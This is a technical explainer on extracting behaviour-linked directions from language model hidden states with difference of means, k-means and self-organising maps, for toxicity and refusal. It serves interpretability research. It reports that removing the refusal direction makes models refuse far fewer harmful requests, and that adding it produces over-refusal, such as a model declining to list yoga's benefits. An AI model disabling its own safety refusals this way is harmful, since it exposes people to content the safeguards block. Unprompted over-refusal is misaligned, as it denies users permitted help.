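# Finding behaviour-linked directions in language models with self-organising maps and other clustering methods

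## Hidden states, directions and clusters

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes the next word from them. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, look for patterns in these lists that go together with a behaviour, such as writing an insult or refusing a request. One method is clustering, which groups similar data points. A researcher records the lists that a model produces on many texts, clusters them, turns each cluster into a direction, and tests whether moving the lists along that direction changes what the model writes. One clustering method used for this is the self-organising map, which fits a grid of vectors to the data so that neighbours on the grid tend to represent similar data.

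### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, has a list of 256,128 tokens, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024). The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In Gemma-2-2B, this vector has 2,304 numbers, and 26 layers then revise it one after another.

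Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it standing. Apart from some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector x of a token:

- x′ = x + Attention(x, vectors of the earlier tokens)
- x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

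A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a 20-token sentence produces 520 hidden states, or about 1.2 million numbers in total. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Information in it persists until a later layer removes it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at one layer can still affect the output many layers later. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole space, along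 with the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore little reason to expect the 17th number of a hidden state to mean anything by itself. It is more natural to look for directions, which may involve all 2,304 numbers.

### The difference of means, steering and ablation

The usual way to find a direction needs two sets of examples, one with a property and one without it. Take the mean hidden state of each set and subtract:

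r = m₁ − m₀

Here m₁ is the mean of the examples with the property and m₀ the mean of those without. In an invented two-dimensional example, two toxic comments have the hidden states (5, 3) and (3, 5), and two harmless comments have (0, 1) and (2, −1). The means are m₁ = (4, 4) and m₀ = (1, 0), so the difference of means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction.

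Steering adds a multiple of the direction r to hidden states while the model generates text, so x becomes x + a r, where a is the steering strength. A positive a moves hidden states towards the property, and a negative a moves them away from it. For example, a = −1 moves the toxic mean (4, 4) to the harmless mean (1, 0). *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026), a study of toxic text, defines the direction from toxic to harmless, so its steering strengths have the opposite sign to those here.

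Ablation removes a hidden state's component along the direction. The size of that component is the dot product x · u, so ablation replaces x with x − (x · u) u. For x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r.

| Hidden state | After steering with a = −0.5 | After ablation |
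|---|---|---|
| Toxic mean (4, 4) | (2.5, 2) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Harmless mean (1, 0) | (−0.5, −2) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| New token (2, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Steering moves every point by the same amount, whether or not its token is related to toxicity, so the distance between the two means does not change. Ablation removes each point's component along r, which makes the two means coincide, so the model's later layers cannot distinguish them. Ablation also moves the harmless mean, which is one way it can damage text that needed no correction.

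### One direction for one behaviour

All this assumes that a property corresponds to a direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, into two claims. The first is that every representation in a model lies along a line, and the second is that a hidden state is the sum of a few such representations. Researchers had already found directions for many properties, including the truth of a statement and the longitude of a place.

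Refusal is the best-known example of a behaviour linked to a single direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examines 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, one difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless requests controlled refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) extends the finding to 14 languages. Directions computed from different languages were roughly parallel, and a direction from one language also controlled refusal in the others.

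These experiments intervene on the model, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation would be. They show that one direction is enough to switch the behaviour. They cannot show whether the model has only one such direction, because quite different vectors can steer a model almost identically. Makarov notes this limit in his review of earlier work.

### Where one direction may be too few

Some concepts cannot be represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues looked for such cases with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. They clustered the latents by similarity and examined the space that each cluster spans. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in calendar order around a circle, and the months arranged the same way. A single direction loses part of this structure.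 For example, if the seven days are projected onto the line through Monday and the centre, Tuesday lands on the same point as Sunday, Wednesday on the same point as Saturday, and Thursday on the same point as Friday. The mean of the seven days doesn't capture the circle either, because it lies at the centre, away from every day.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the hidden state of the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt with the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having the circle does not guarantee that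 a model can use it. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes, and could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method had missed them.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a model uses the arcs between the days on the circle. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average hidden states of the seven days and moved hidden states along it in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near a day and changed quickly between two days. The arcs might still encode the time of day, since Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Pushing a hidden state halfway to the next day changed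 the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

The days of the week are a discrete concept, so a test on colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work, might give a different result. If their result holds more widely, it supports describing a concept by several separate centres rather than a smooth curve, and is a reason to distrust any centre that falls between two groups.

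Gupta and colleagues also found that, in ordinary web text, the hidden states for a single day of the week scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once they subtracted that common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the hidden states formed seven distinct groups. A clustering method that works on the raw hidden states could easily group them by context rather than by day.

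One behaviour's name may cover several things. Toxic comments, as Makarov notes, include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups, and a model need not represent these in the same way. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes the point mathematically. Moving every hidden state by the difference of means turns one cloud of points into another with the least total movement if both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped around a single centre) and have the same spread as each other in every direction. If a cloud has several clusters, moving them all by the same amount in the same direction may not suit any of them.

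Refusal also has several forms. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. The prompts included unsafe requests, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and it was typically 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions. Each direction was computed from only 32 prompts of each kind, so noise could account for part of the difference between directions. However, the directions for safety refusals grouped together, which noise alone would be unlikely to produce.

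Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. The manner of refusal differed, with one direction leading the models to talk about policy and another leading them to ask for more detail. Ablation separated the directions better. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined about 30 to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, describes two similar results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing.

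One well-chosen vector often does change the behaviour, so the single-direction account still describes how to control the model, but it describes what the model represents much less well.

### Grouping hidden states without labels

Clustering looks for groups in the hidden states of the toxic comments, so the researcher needs to know which texts are toxic but doesn't need labels for the kinds of toxicity. If the comments were already sorted into insults and threats, it would be easy to compute a separate difference of means for each. Such labels usually don't exist, though, and people's categories may not match the groups in the hidden states.

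The simplest common method is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the data, for instance on randomly chosen points. It then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

In an invented example, two insults have hidden states at (4, 0) and (4, 2), two threats have hidden states at (−4, 0) and (−4, 2), and the mean for harmless comments is (0, 0). The mean of the four toxic comments is (0, 1), so the difference of means is also (0, 1). It captures the small vertical shift that insults and threats share, but their larger horizontal shifts cancel out. With k = 2 and starting centres on one insult and one threat, k-means settles on (4, 1) and (−4, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from each centre gives two directions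 about four times as long as the difference of means, each with a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to it.

The same four points show how k-means can fail. If both starting centres fall on the insults, k-means groups the lower insult with the lower threat and the upper insult with the upper threat, then stops with centres at (0, 0) and (0, 2). Neither centre represents a kind of toxicity. K-means also returns k clusters even when the data contain no groups. However, Abdullaev and colleagues show examples of harmful instructions that k-means sorted into coherent topics using only hidden states from a Llama and a Qwen model. Makarov deliberately leaves open whether toxic comments form separate regions in the same way.

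Unlike k-means, a self-organising map arranges its centres on a grid, and moving one centre during training also moves its neighbours. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to derive directions from such a map. It studied refusal, on the view that a concept may span several closely related directions. With either method, each centre gives only a candidate direction until someone tests its effect on the model's behaviour. Such tests are needed to determine whether grouping hidden states, without labels for the groups, can find directions that the overall mean misses.

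## Collecting the hidden states

Before clustering, a researcher chooses which texts to run through the model, which tokens and which layer to record, and which vectors to discard. K-means and self-organising maps both group vectors by distance, so if the largest differences among the vectors come from the topic or length of the texts, the clusters will follow topic or length.

### What the two sets share

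A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets. If the toxic comments come from a gaming forum and the harmless ones from an encyclopaedia's discussion pages, the direction will partly reflect the difference between those two sources. Ideally, the two sets match in topic, length, source and style, and differ only in the behaviour.

The usual contrast for refusal compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so the two sets differ in both harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues separated these by sorting prompts into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. When they compared refused with answered requests among harmless prompts only, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the usual one. Among harmful prompts only, the similarity was about 0.5.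 Much of the usual "refusal direction" therefore seems to represent harm. However, the harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, so comparing them doesn't completely separate refusal from harm.

Differences in topic can also be mistaken for differences in behaviour. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt that should lead to a refusal. The subjects fell into 18 domains, the largest covering 12% of the prompts, and each kind of refusal drew on many domains. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then steered Gemma with directions rebuilt from the new prompts. Rewriting unsafe requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings shifted only 4 to 7 refusals out of 50, which may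 be chance, and two had no effect. So topic alone can't explain the directions, but the evidence that they follow the kind of refusal is patchy.

For ten of their eleven categories, the researchers used the same pool of harmless prompts. Any peculiarity of that pool affects all ten directions equally, so it cannot explain why they differ, although it can make them look more alike. The refused prompts often came from other datasets, whose style could also affect the directions. That effect seems small here, because the direction for unsafe requests from the CoCoNot benchmark was closer to the direction for hate speech from the SorryBench benchmark (cosine 0.88) than to the direction for CoCoNot requests that treat the model as a person (0.59).

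None of these checks covers length. A quick test is to subtract the mean of short harmless texts from the mean of long harmless texts and compare the result with the behaviour's direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 is a warning that the behaviour's direction may partly reflect length. The same test works for source, topic or the use of capital letters.

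The texts should also resemble those the direction will act on. Makarov collected hidden states from comments written by people, then steered a model while it continued prompts. The model generated about three quarters of the steered tokens itself, and the prompt tokens fell into the clusters in different proportions from the comment tokens.

### Where labels enter

Someone must label the texts as toxic or harmless before they are clustered, so the clustering is unsupervised only within each set. Makarov used 2,000 comments with the label "toxic" and 2,000 with none of the dataset's six toxicity labels, so that comments marked only as obscene would not end up in the harmless set. Makarov then ran k-means on each set separately.

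Labelling errors affect the harmless and toxic sets differently. If a tenth of the comments in the harmless set are toxic ones mislabelled at random, the harmless mean moves a tenth of the way towards the toxic mean. The difference of means becomes a tenth shorter but keeps its direction. If the raters consistently missed one kind of toxicity, such as sarcasm, the direction changes too. Harmless comments in the toxic set can form their own cluster, with a centre close to the harmless mean.

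If refusal labels depend on what the model did, the researcher needs a way to judge its responses. Joad and colleagues compared two automatic judges with three human annotators. On the 401 of 450 responses where the annotators agreed, a classifier called WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time, and a search for stock phrases matched them 90% of the time. The annotators disagreed on responses that asked for clarification or gave partial help, and a researcher may prefer to leave these out. These labels apply only to the model that was tested, because another model may refuse different prompts.

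### Which token to record

A chat model's template wraps each request in the same fixed text, so the last token before the answer is identical for every prompt, and hidden states at this position can differ only because of the text before it. Joad and colleagues treat this position as the point where the model commits to a response, which makes it a natural choice for studying refusal. It may be a poor choice for studying information about the request's content, since information about harm may already be present at the last token of the user's message.

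An ordinary comment has no such fixed token. Its last token may be a full stop, an insult or the word where the researcher cut the text off. Clustering the hidden states of last tokens is therefore likely to separate punctuation from words, and listing the tokens in each cluster would quickly show this.

Recording the hidden state at every token keeps local detail, such as the one insult in a long comment. However, the label applies to the whole comment, and most tokens in a toxic comment are ordinary words and punctuation, so the clusters may reflect parts of speech instead of toxicity. Long comments also supply more points than short ones. Makarov limited this imbalance by keeping at most 16 evenly spaced tokens per comment, which gave about 30,000 points for each class.

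Averaging hidden states over a text smooths out individual words and keeps what runs through the whole text, such as its topic and tone. One insult among 50 tokens contributes a fiftieth of the mean. Text means also lie close together and far from most single tokens. With four clusters of text means, Makarov found that the distance from a typical token to the toxic mean was 1.8 to 3.6 times the distance between the two centres farthest apart. All four centres were nearly the same distance from the token, so knowing which was nearest was of little use. With 32 clusters of single tokens, the ratio was 0.26 to 0.90. Text means can be used to find a single direction that applies to every token, but a method that steers each token according to its nearest cluster needs clusters of single tokens.

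### Which layer to record

The safest way to choose a layer is to test several. The researcher computes a direction at each layer, steers with it on prompts that weren't used to compute it, and keeps the layer that works best. The researcher then measures the final result on a third set of prompts, because the best of 26 layers will have done well on the second set partly by luck.

Joad and colleagues used held-out prompts to choose layers and token positions, and the best choice depended on the intervention as well as the model. In Llama-3-8B, they steered at layer 16 with a direction from the token just before the answer, but for ablation they took the direction from layer 12, at the token that ends the user's turn. Makarov instead fixed the layer at half the model's depth and repeated the main comparisons at a quarter and three quarters. Fixing the layer makes a chance result less likely,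 but the fixed layer may not be the best one.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about skipping the steering and choosing the layer where the behaviour is easiest to detect. The researchers used lenses, which translate a vector from inside the model into predictions about words, to show which words the vector favours. They applied the lenses to six kinds of component in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the MLP, and ranked the components by how many toxic words the lenses found. They then subtracted a toxicity direction at each kind of component and measured the toxicity of the generated text.

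In Llama-3-8B, MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, yet changing them reduced toxic output the most, by 34%. MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, but changing them made the output more toxic. Changing the input to attention, the best target in GPT-2, had almost no effect in Llama.

The rank correlation between detection and effect in Llama was −0.43. With only six kinds of component, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, arises by chance about four times in ten, so the study doesn't show that detection and effect are negatively related in general. The lens scores also favour openly toxic words, and the comparison covers components rather than layers. Even so, the MLP results are clear examples of detection picking out components that have little effect. A badly chosen layer can cause the same problem, where the two sets of hidden states separate cleanly but the direction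 between them barely changes the output.

### Outliers, centring and scaling

Makarov found that in Granite-3.1-2B, a small open model from IBM, the hidden state of a text's first token had a median norm (length) of 4,146 at layer 20, compared with 14.4 for the other tokens. Such a token is called an attention sink because much of the attention from later tokens goes to it, whatever word it is.

Keeping the first token can make a difference in text length look like a difference in behaviour. The first token would add a vector of length 4,146 / 20 ≈ 207 to the mean of a 20-token comment, but about 41 to the mean of a 100-token comment. If toxic comments were shorter on average, the difference of means would point mostly along the first token's vector.

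Makarov dropped the first position of every text and any position whose norm exceeded ten times the median of its batch. The norm filter removed nothing on Gemma. On Granite, it removed only the openings of eight comments that consisted of one repeated character. Such outliers are visible in a table of norms by position before clustering. After clustering, they tend to appear as a small, remote cluster made up of a single position.

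Smaller differences in scale matter too. The squared Euclidean distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences in each coordinate, so a coordinate that varies widely can outweigh the rest. In an invented example, two insults have the hidden states (100, 1) and (130, 1), and a threat has (105, 9). The second coordinate separates insults from threats, but the first varies much more. We divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, which is 20 for the first and 4 for the second.

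| Pair | Distance before scaling | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| First insult and second insult | 30 | 1.5 |
| First insult and threat | 9.4 | 2.0 |

Before scaling, the first insult is closer to the threat than to the other insult. Scaling reverses this. Scaling does not always help, because it also enlarges coordinates that contain only noise, and individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Cluster centres computed from scaled data need to be multiplied by the standard deviations used for scaling before they are used to steer. Makarov did not test the effect of scaling, so it is sensible to cluster with and without it and check whether the same groups appear.

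Centring subtracts the overall mean from every point. This changes neither the distances between points nor the difference of means, so it matters only for methods that compare angles. Subtracting a separate mean for each context does change the distances, and Gupta and colleagues used this to reveal the seven weekday groups in ordinary web text.

### How many examples

To see whether a direction is stable, split the texts at random into two halves with no text in common, compute the direction from each half and take the cosine of the two. If s is the length of the true difference of means and e is the typical length of the error in each estimate, then in a space of many dimensions

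cosine ≈ s² / (s² + e²)

The squared error e² is inversely proportional to the number of examples. If two halves with 32 examples per side give a cosine of 0.8, then e² is s²/4. With 128 examples per side, e² would fall to s²/16 and the cosine would rise to about 0.94. A cluster contains only part of the data, so its direction is noisier than the overall one. For example, splitting 32 examples into four equal clusters leaves eight in each.

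Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts per side from the same category and found average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 between the resulting directions, so sampling noise explains little of the much larger differences between categories. Some of the draws must have overlapped, which inflates these cosines. SorryBench has only 50 hate-speech prompts, so any two draws of 32 share at least 14. But small samples that did not overlap, drawn from a pool of about 20,000 prompts, also gave directions close to that of the whole pool, with an average cosine of 0.96 according to the paper's text and 0.92 according to its table.

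Changing the dataset made more difference. Directions from the large pool had an average cosine similarity of only 0.70 with a direction from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones. The similar wording of the harmless and unsafe prompts may explain part of the drop. Comparing halves of a single dataset cannot reveal errors specific to that dataset, because both halves share them.

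Overlapping samples make a direction look more stable than it is. Makarov calculates that two independent samples differ from each other about √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much as a random 80% of one sample differs from the whole sample. Tokens from the same text are also related, so 30,000 tokens from 2,000 comments provide less information than 30,000 independent examples. When the data is split in half, all the tokens from a text have to stay in the same half.

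The stability of a direction's effect on behaviour has to be tested separately. Joad and colleagues found that using up to 128 prompts instead of 32 changed Gemma's refusal rates under steering by at most 0.04, but the steering was so strong that the model refused nearly everything anyway. Ablation was more sensitive to the choice of prompts. Five random draws of 33 prompts, spread over all eleven categories, gave directions whose removal eliminated between 17% and 64% of refusals in a Qwen model.

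Narrow data also cause problems for other methods. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a hidden state, and its weights define a direction. In an informal experiment described on an online forum, probes trained on about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity, learned different directions when only the random seed changed. The experimenter attributed this to the small, narrow dataset. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, many directions can separate the two sets perfectly, and the seed can affect which one training finds. A difference of means doesn't depend on a seed, but it can also change if different examples are used.

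### Checklist before clustering

- Compare the two sets for topic, length, source and wording, and test whether any of these gives a similar direction.
- Read a sample of texts from each side to check the labels.
- Record the kind of token or text average that the later intervention will use.
- Choose the layer by its effect on held-out prompts, and keep a further set for the final test.
- List the norms by position and remove padding, attention sinks and extreme outliers.
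- Compare directions from separate halves of the texts, then from a second dataset.
- Make sure that the smallest cluster will still contain enough separate texts.

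## Training a self-organising map on hidden states

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organising map in the early 1980s. Each unit of the map has a place on a grid, usually a two-dimensional one, and a vector with as many numbers as a hidden state. Training changes the vector but not the place. Papers often call the units neurons, although they are not part of the language model.

### The update rule

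Training goes through the hidden states one at a time:

1. Give every unit a starting vector.
2. Draw a data point x.
3. Find the best matching unit, whose vector is closest to x.
4. Move every unit's vector w towards x by the rule w′ = w + a h (x − w).
5. Reduce a slightly and return to step 2.

The learning rate a is the fraction of the distance to x that the best matching unit covers. The neighbourhood function h sets how far the other units follow. It equals 1 for the best matching unit and falls with distance on the grid. A common choice is the Gaussian

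h = exp(−d² / (2s²))

where d is the grid distance from the best matching unit and s is the width. The distance between two units' vectors plays no part in h, so grid neighbours move together even when their vectors are far apart. This is how the grid becomes ordered during training.

Suppose three units in a row have vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the data point is x = (1.2, 1), and a = 0.5. The middle unit is closest, so it moves halfway to x. Its two neighbours are at grid distance 1. With a width of 1, h is exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 for both, and they move 30% of the way to x. With a width of 0.3, h is about 0.0039, and they move 0.2% of the way.

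| Unit | Start | Distance to x | After one step, width 1 | After one step, width 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0, 0) | 1.56 | (0.36, 0.30) | (0.002, 0.002) |
| Middle | (1, 0) | 1.02 | (1.10, 0.50) | (1.10, 0.50) |
| Right | (2, 0) | 1.28 | (1.76, 0.30) | (1.998, 0.002) |

At width 1 the whole row bends towards the new point. At width 0.3 only one unit moves noticeably.

### A map with a single unit

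With one unit, h is always 1 and the rule becomes w′ = w + a (x − w). The unit should end up near the mean of the data, and we can calculate exactly how near.

Let m be the mean of the data and V the total variance, which is the average squared distance of a data point from m. Subtracting m from both sides of the rule gives

w′ − m = (1 − a)(w − m) + a (x − m)

Now square the lengths and average over all possible draws. If the draws are independent, the cross term disappears, because x − m averages to zero whatever w is. If E is the expected squared distance before the step, the expected squared distance after it is (1 − a)² E + a² V. Repeating this T times from an initial squared distance D gives

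expected squared distance = (1 − a)^(2T) D + (a / (2 − a)) (1 − (1 − a)^(2T)) V

The term with D is what remains of the starting position. With a = 0.01, it shrinks to 0.00004 D after 500 steps. The term with V is noise from the most recent draws, and it levels off at aV / (2 − a), or about 0.005 V. The unit's typical distance from the mean is then 7% of a data point's, so the unit estimates the mean as accurately as an average of 199 independent draws. With a constant rate, the unit never settles completely. If the rate at step t is 1/t, the unit always equals the average of the points drawn so far, and Piras and colleagues note that one pass through the data then ends exactly at the mean.

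They also state a bound for a constant rate below 1/2, as Proposition 1 of their paper. In the notation used here, it reads

‖w − m‖ ≤ (1 − a)^T ‖w₀ − m‖ + aV

where w₀ is the starting vector and ‖ ‖ means length. As printed, this is wrong. The left side depends on which points happened to come up, but the right side doesn't, so the bound would have to hold for every sequence of draws. Suppose the data are the numbers 1 and −1, equally likely, so that m = 0 and V = 1. Start the unit at 0 with a = 0.1. The bound keeps it within 0.1 of the mean for ever, but two draws of 1 in a row take it to 0.19.

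Averaging over the draws doesn't fix the bound, because the left side is a length and V is a squared length. If the data are 0.1 and −0.1 instead, V is 0.01 and the bound allows a distance of 0.001, but the first draw moves the unit 0.01, whichever number is drawn.

The error seems to have come in when the bound was copied from its source. The proof treats the one-unit map as stochastic gradient descent, a method that reduces an average error by correcting for one randomly chosen example at a time. Here the error for a point x is half its squared distance from the unit. The proof then cites a theorem in Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023). Applied to this case, that theorem gives

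expected ‖w − m‖² ≤ (1 − a)^T D + 2aV

Garrigos and Gower's bound has both the expectation and the squares. They prove it for an average over finitely many examples and remark that it extends to draws from a distribution. *SGD* (2019), an earlier paper on stochastic gradient descent, has a bound of the same form under weaker conditions, also for the expected squared distance. Piras and colleagues' bound is unchanged in the published conference version.

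The exact formula shows that the error in the printed bound does not affect the paper's conclusion. Restoring the expectation and the squares makes the bound true, with a noise term half as large as the one in the cited theorem. With a small enough learning rate and enough steps, the unit gets as close to the mean as we like, on average. Subtracting the harmless mean from that single unit then gives nearly the usual difference of means, so the older method is a special case of the map. But k-means with one cluster gives the mean exactly, so this result is no reason to prefer a map to k-means.

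The proof doesn't extend to several units. A point's best matching unit can change as the units move, and each unit also responds to its neighbours' points. The usual form of the map does not minimise a single overall error, so we can't use the theorems about gradient descent to guarantee where the units end up.

### How the neighbourhood width changes the result

We can still work out where the units rest if the map does settle. Let pⱼ be the share of data points whose best matching unit is unit j, also called the unit's occupancy, and let mⱼ be the mean of those points. A unit i stops moving on average when

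wᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ hᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σⱼ pⱼ hᵢⱼ

where hᵢⱼ is the value of the neighbourhood function between units i and j. Each unit therefore rests at a weighted average of its own points and its neighbours' points. If h is zero for every other unit, the formula reduces to wᵢ = mᵢ. That is also the condition under which k-means stops.

Suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and each of three units in a row has one group.

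| Position of the group | Unit's resting place, width 1 | Unit's resting place, width 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 4.01 |
| 10 | 7.13 | 9.98 |

At width 1, the first unit ends up more than halfway from its own group to the next, where there are no data. A direction computed from that unit would mix the two groups. The usual remedy is to start with a wide neighbourhood, which spreads the units over the data in a sensible order, and narrow it during training so that each unit ends near its own points.

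Piras and colleagues trained a map of 16 units on a 4 by 4 hexagonal grid, where interior units have six neighbours. Training ran for 10,000 steps on hidden states from 4,000 harmful prompts, starting with a narrow Gaussian width of 0.3 and a learning rate that fell from 0.01 to a third of that. At this width, the fraction of its distance to x that a neighbour at distance 1 moves is only exp(−1/0.18) ≈ 0.0039 times the winner's fraction. Even if a unit has six neighbours, each with as many points as the unit itself, the neighbours' points contribute only about 2.3% of the weight in its equilibrium position. Training is therefore close to online k-means, which moves the nearest centre a little after each point. This conclusion comes from calculations using the published settings; the paper itself presents the map as an alternative to k-means.

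The arithmetic depends on how the software measures grid distance and whether it changes the width. The paper calls its training routine train_random. That name and the learning-rate schedule both match MiniSom, a small open-source library, so the researchers probably used it. Cytoflow, a package for analysing measurements of cells, includes a copy of MiniSom's code. In that copy, neighbouring rows of a hexagonal grid are √3/2 apart and shifted by half a unit, which puts all six neighbours exactly 1 unit away. The 0.4% figure is therefore correct at the start of training.

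By default, the same code also shrinks the width to a third of its initial value. A width of 0.3 would fall to 0.1, and the neighbours would barely move. But the documentation gives a different default, which takes the width towards 1. Under that rule, a width of 0.3 would grow during training, and by the end a neighbour would cover 61% as large a fraction of its distance to the input as the winner does. The map would then differ greatly from k-means. Reproducing such a map therefore requires the rule for the width as well as its initial value.

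With such a narrow neighbourhood, the choice between a hexagonal and a square grid hardly matters. Piras and colleagues chose hexagons because all six neighbours are equally distant, which they say preserves neighbourhoods better. On a square grid, the diagonal neighbours are √2 grid units away and would move only 0.0015% as far as the winner.

### Starting vectors and the number of steps

The starting vectors matter more when neighbours hardly move. By default, MiniSom gives every unit a random vector of length 1. Makarov's figures for Granite show that hidden states can be more than ten times as long. The first unit to win moves towards the data and may then be closer to nearly every later point than the units still near the origin. It can keep winning while the others stay where they started. A wide neighbourhood would pull the others towards the data too, but a width of 0.3 does not.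 The direction from a unit that has never won depends mostly on its random starting vector.

One way to avoid this is to start each unit on a randomly chosen data point. Another is to spread the units over the plane of the first two principal components, the two directions in which the data vary most, so that the grid is ordered from the beginning. MiniSom's version places the grid around the origin instead of the data's mean, so it is best to subtract the mean from the hidden states before training and add it back to the units afterwards. Piras and colleagues mention random and principal-component starts in their account of the algorithm. In their plots, the 16 units cover the dense parts of the data, so units that never win don't seem to have been a problem in their maps.

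The number of steps also needs checking for each unit. Over the 10,000 steps, the learning rates in the refusal study add up to about 55. Each time a unit wins, the remaining share of its starting vector is multiplied by 1 − a, where a is the learning rate at that step. A unit that wins a sixteenth of the steps keeps exp(−55/16) ≈ 3% of its starting vector, which is negligible. One that wins only 1% of them keeps about 58%, so if it started on a data point, more than half of the resulting vector is that single hidden state. This is most likely to affect rare kinds of behaviour, so it's worth training for longer and checking that the units with the lowest occupancy have stopped changing.

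MiniSom's train_random routine repeats the list of data points until it has one entry per training step, then shuffles the list. Despite the routine's name, it doesn't draw points independently. With 4,000 prompts and 10,000 steps, the first 2,000 prompts in the dataset are used three times each and the other 2,000 twice, so the first half of the dataset supplies 60% of the steps. If the prompts are sorted by subject, some subjects get more weight than others only because of their position in the dataset. Making the number of steps a multiple of the number of data points ensures that each point is used equally often.

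### Does a map avoid the assumption of round clusters?

Piras and colleagues prefer the map partly because k-means implicitly assumes round clusters, while a map makes only mild assumptions about the data. Their description of k-means is fair, since it minimises the squared distance to the nearest centre, which works best when clusters are round and similar in size. But the map uses the same distance to find the best matching unit, so with the same centres, both methods assign every point to the same cluster. The boundary between two clusters is always flat and halfway between their centres. The neighbourhood function can change the position of the centres, but not the shape of that boundary.

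Two long, thin clusters show the problem. Suppose the data are spread evenly along two parallel strips, each 12 long and very thin, with a gap of 4 between them. If each strip has its own centre, the mean squared distance to the nearest centre is 12²/12 = 12. If the centres instead split the data into a left half and a right half, each covers a length of 6 on both strips. The mean squared distance is then 6²/12 + 2² = 7, where the first term is the spread along the strips and the second is the squared distance from a centre to either strip. K-means minimises this mean squared distance, so it tends to cut both strips in half, as does a two-unit map with a narrow neighbourhood.

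Using more units helps. With twelve, six can line up along each strip, forming a chain of small clusters that follows the strip's long shape. K-means with twelve centres can do the same, but a well-ordered map also records which units are next to each other. Neighbouring units in the same strip are 2 apart, while units facing each other across the gap are 4 apart, and a researcher can use these distances to join the small clusters into two long ones. So the map can help describe a cluster that isn't round, but only if it has several units per cluster and the grid order is meaningful.

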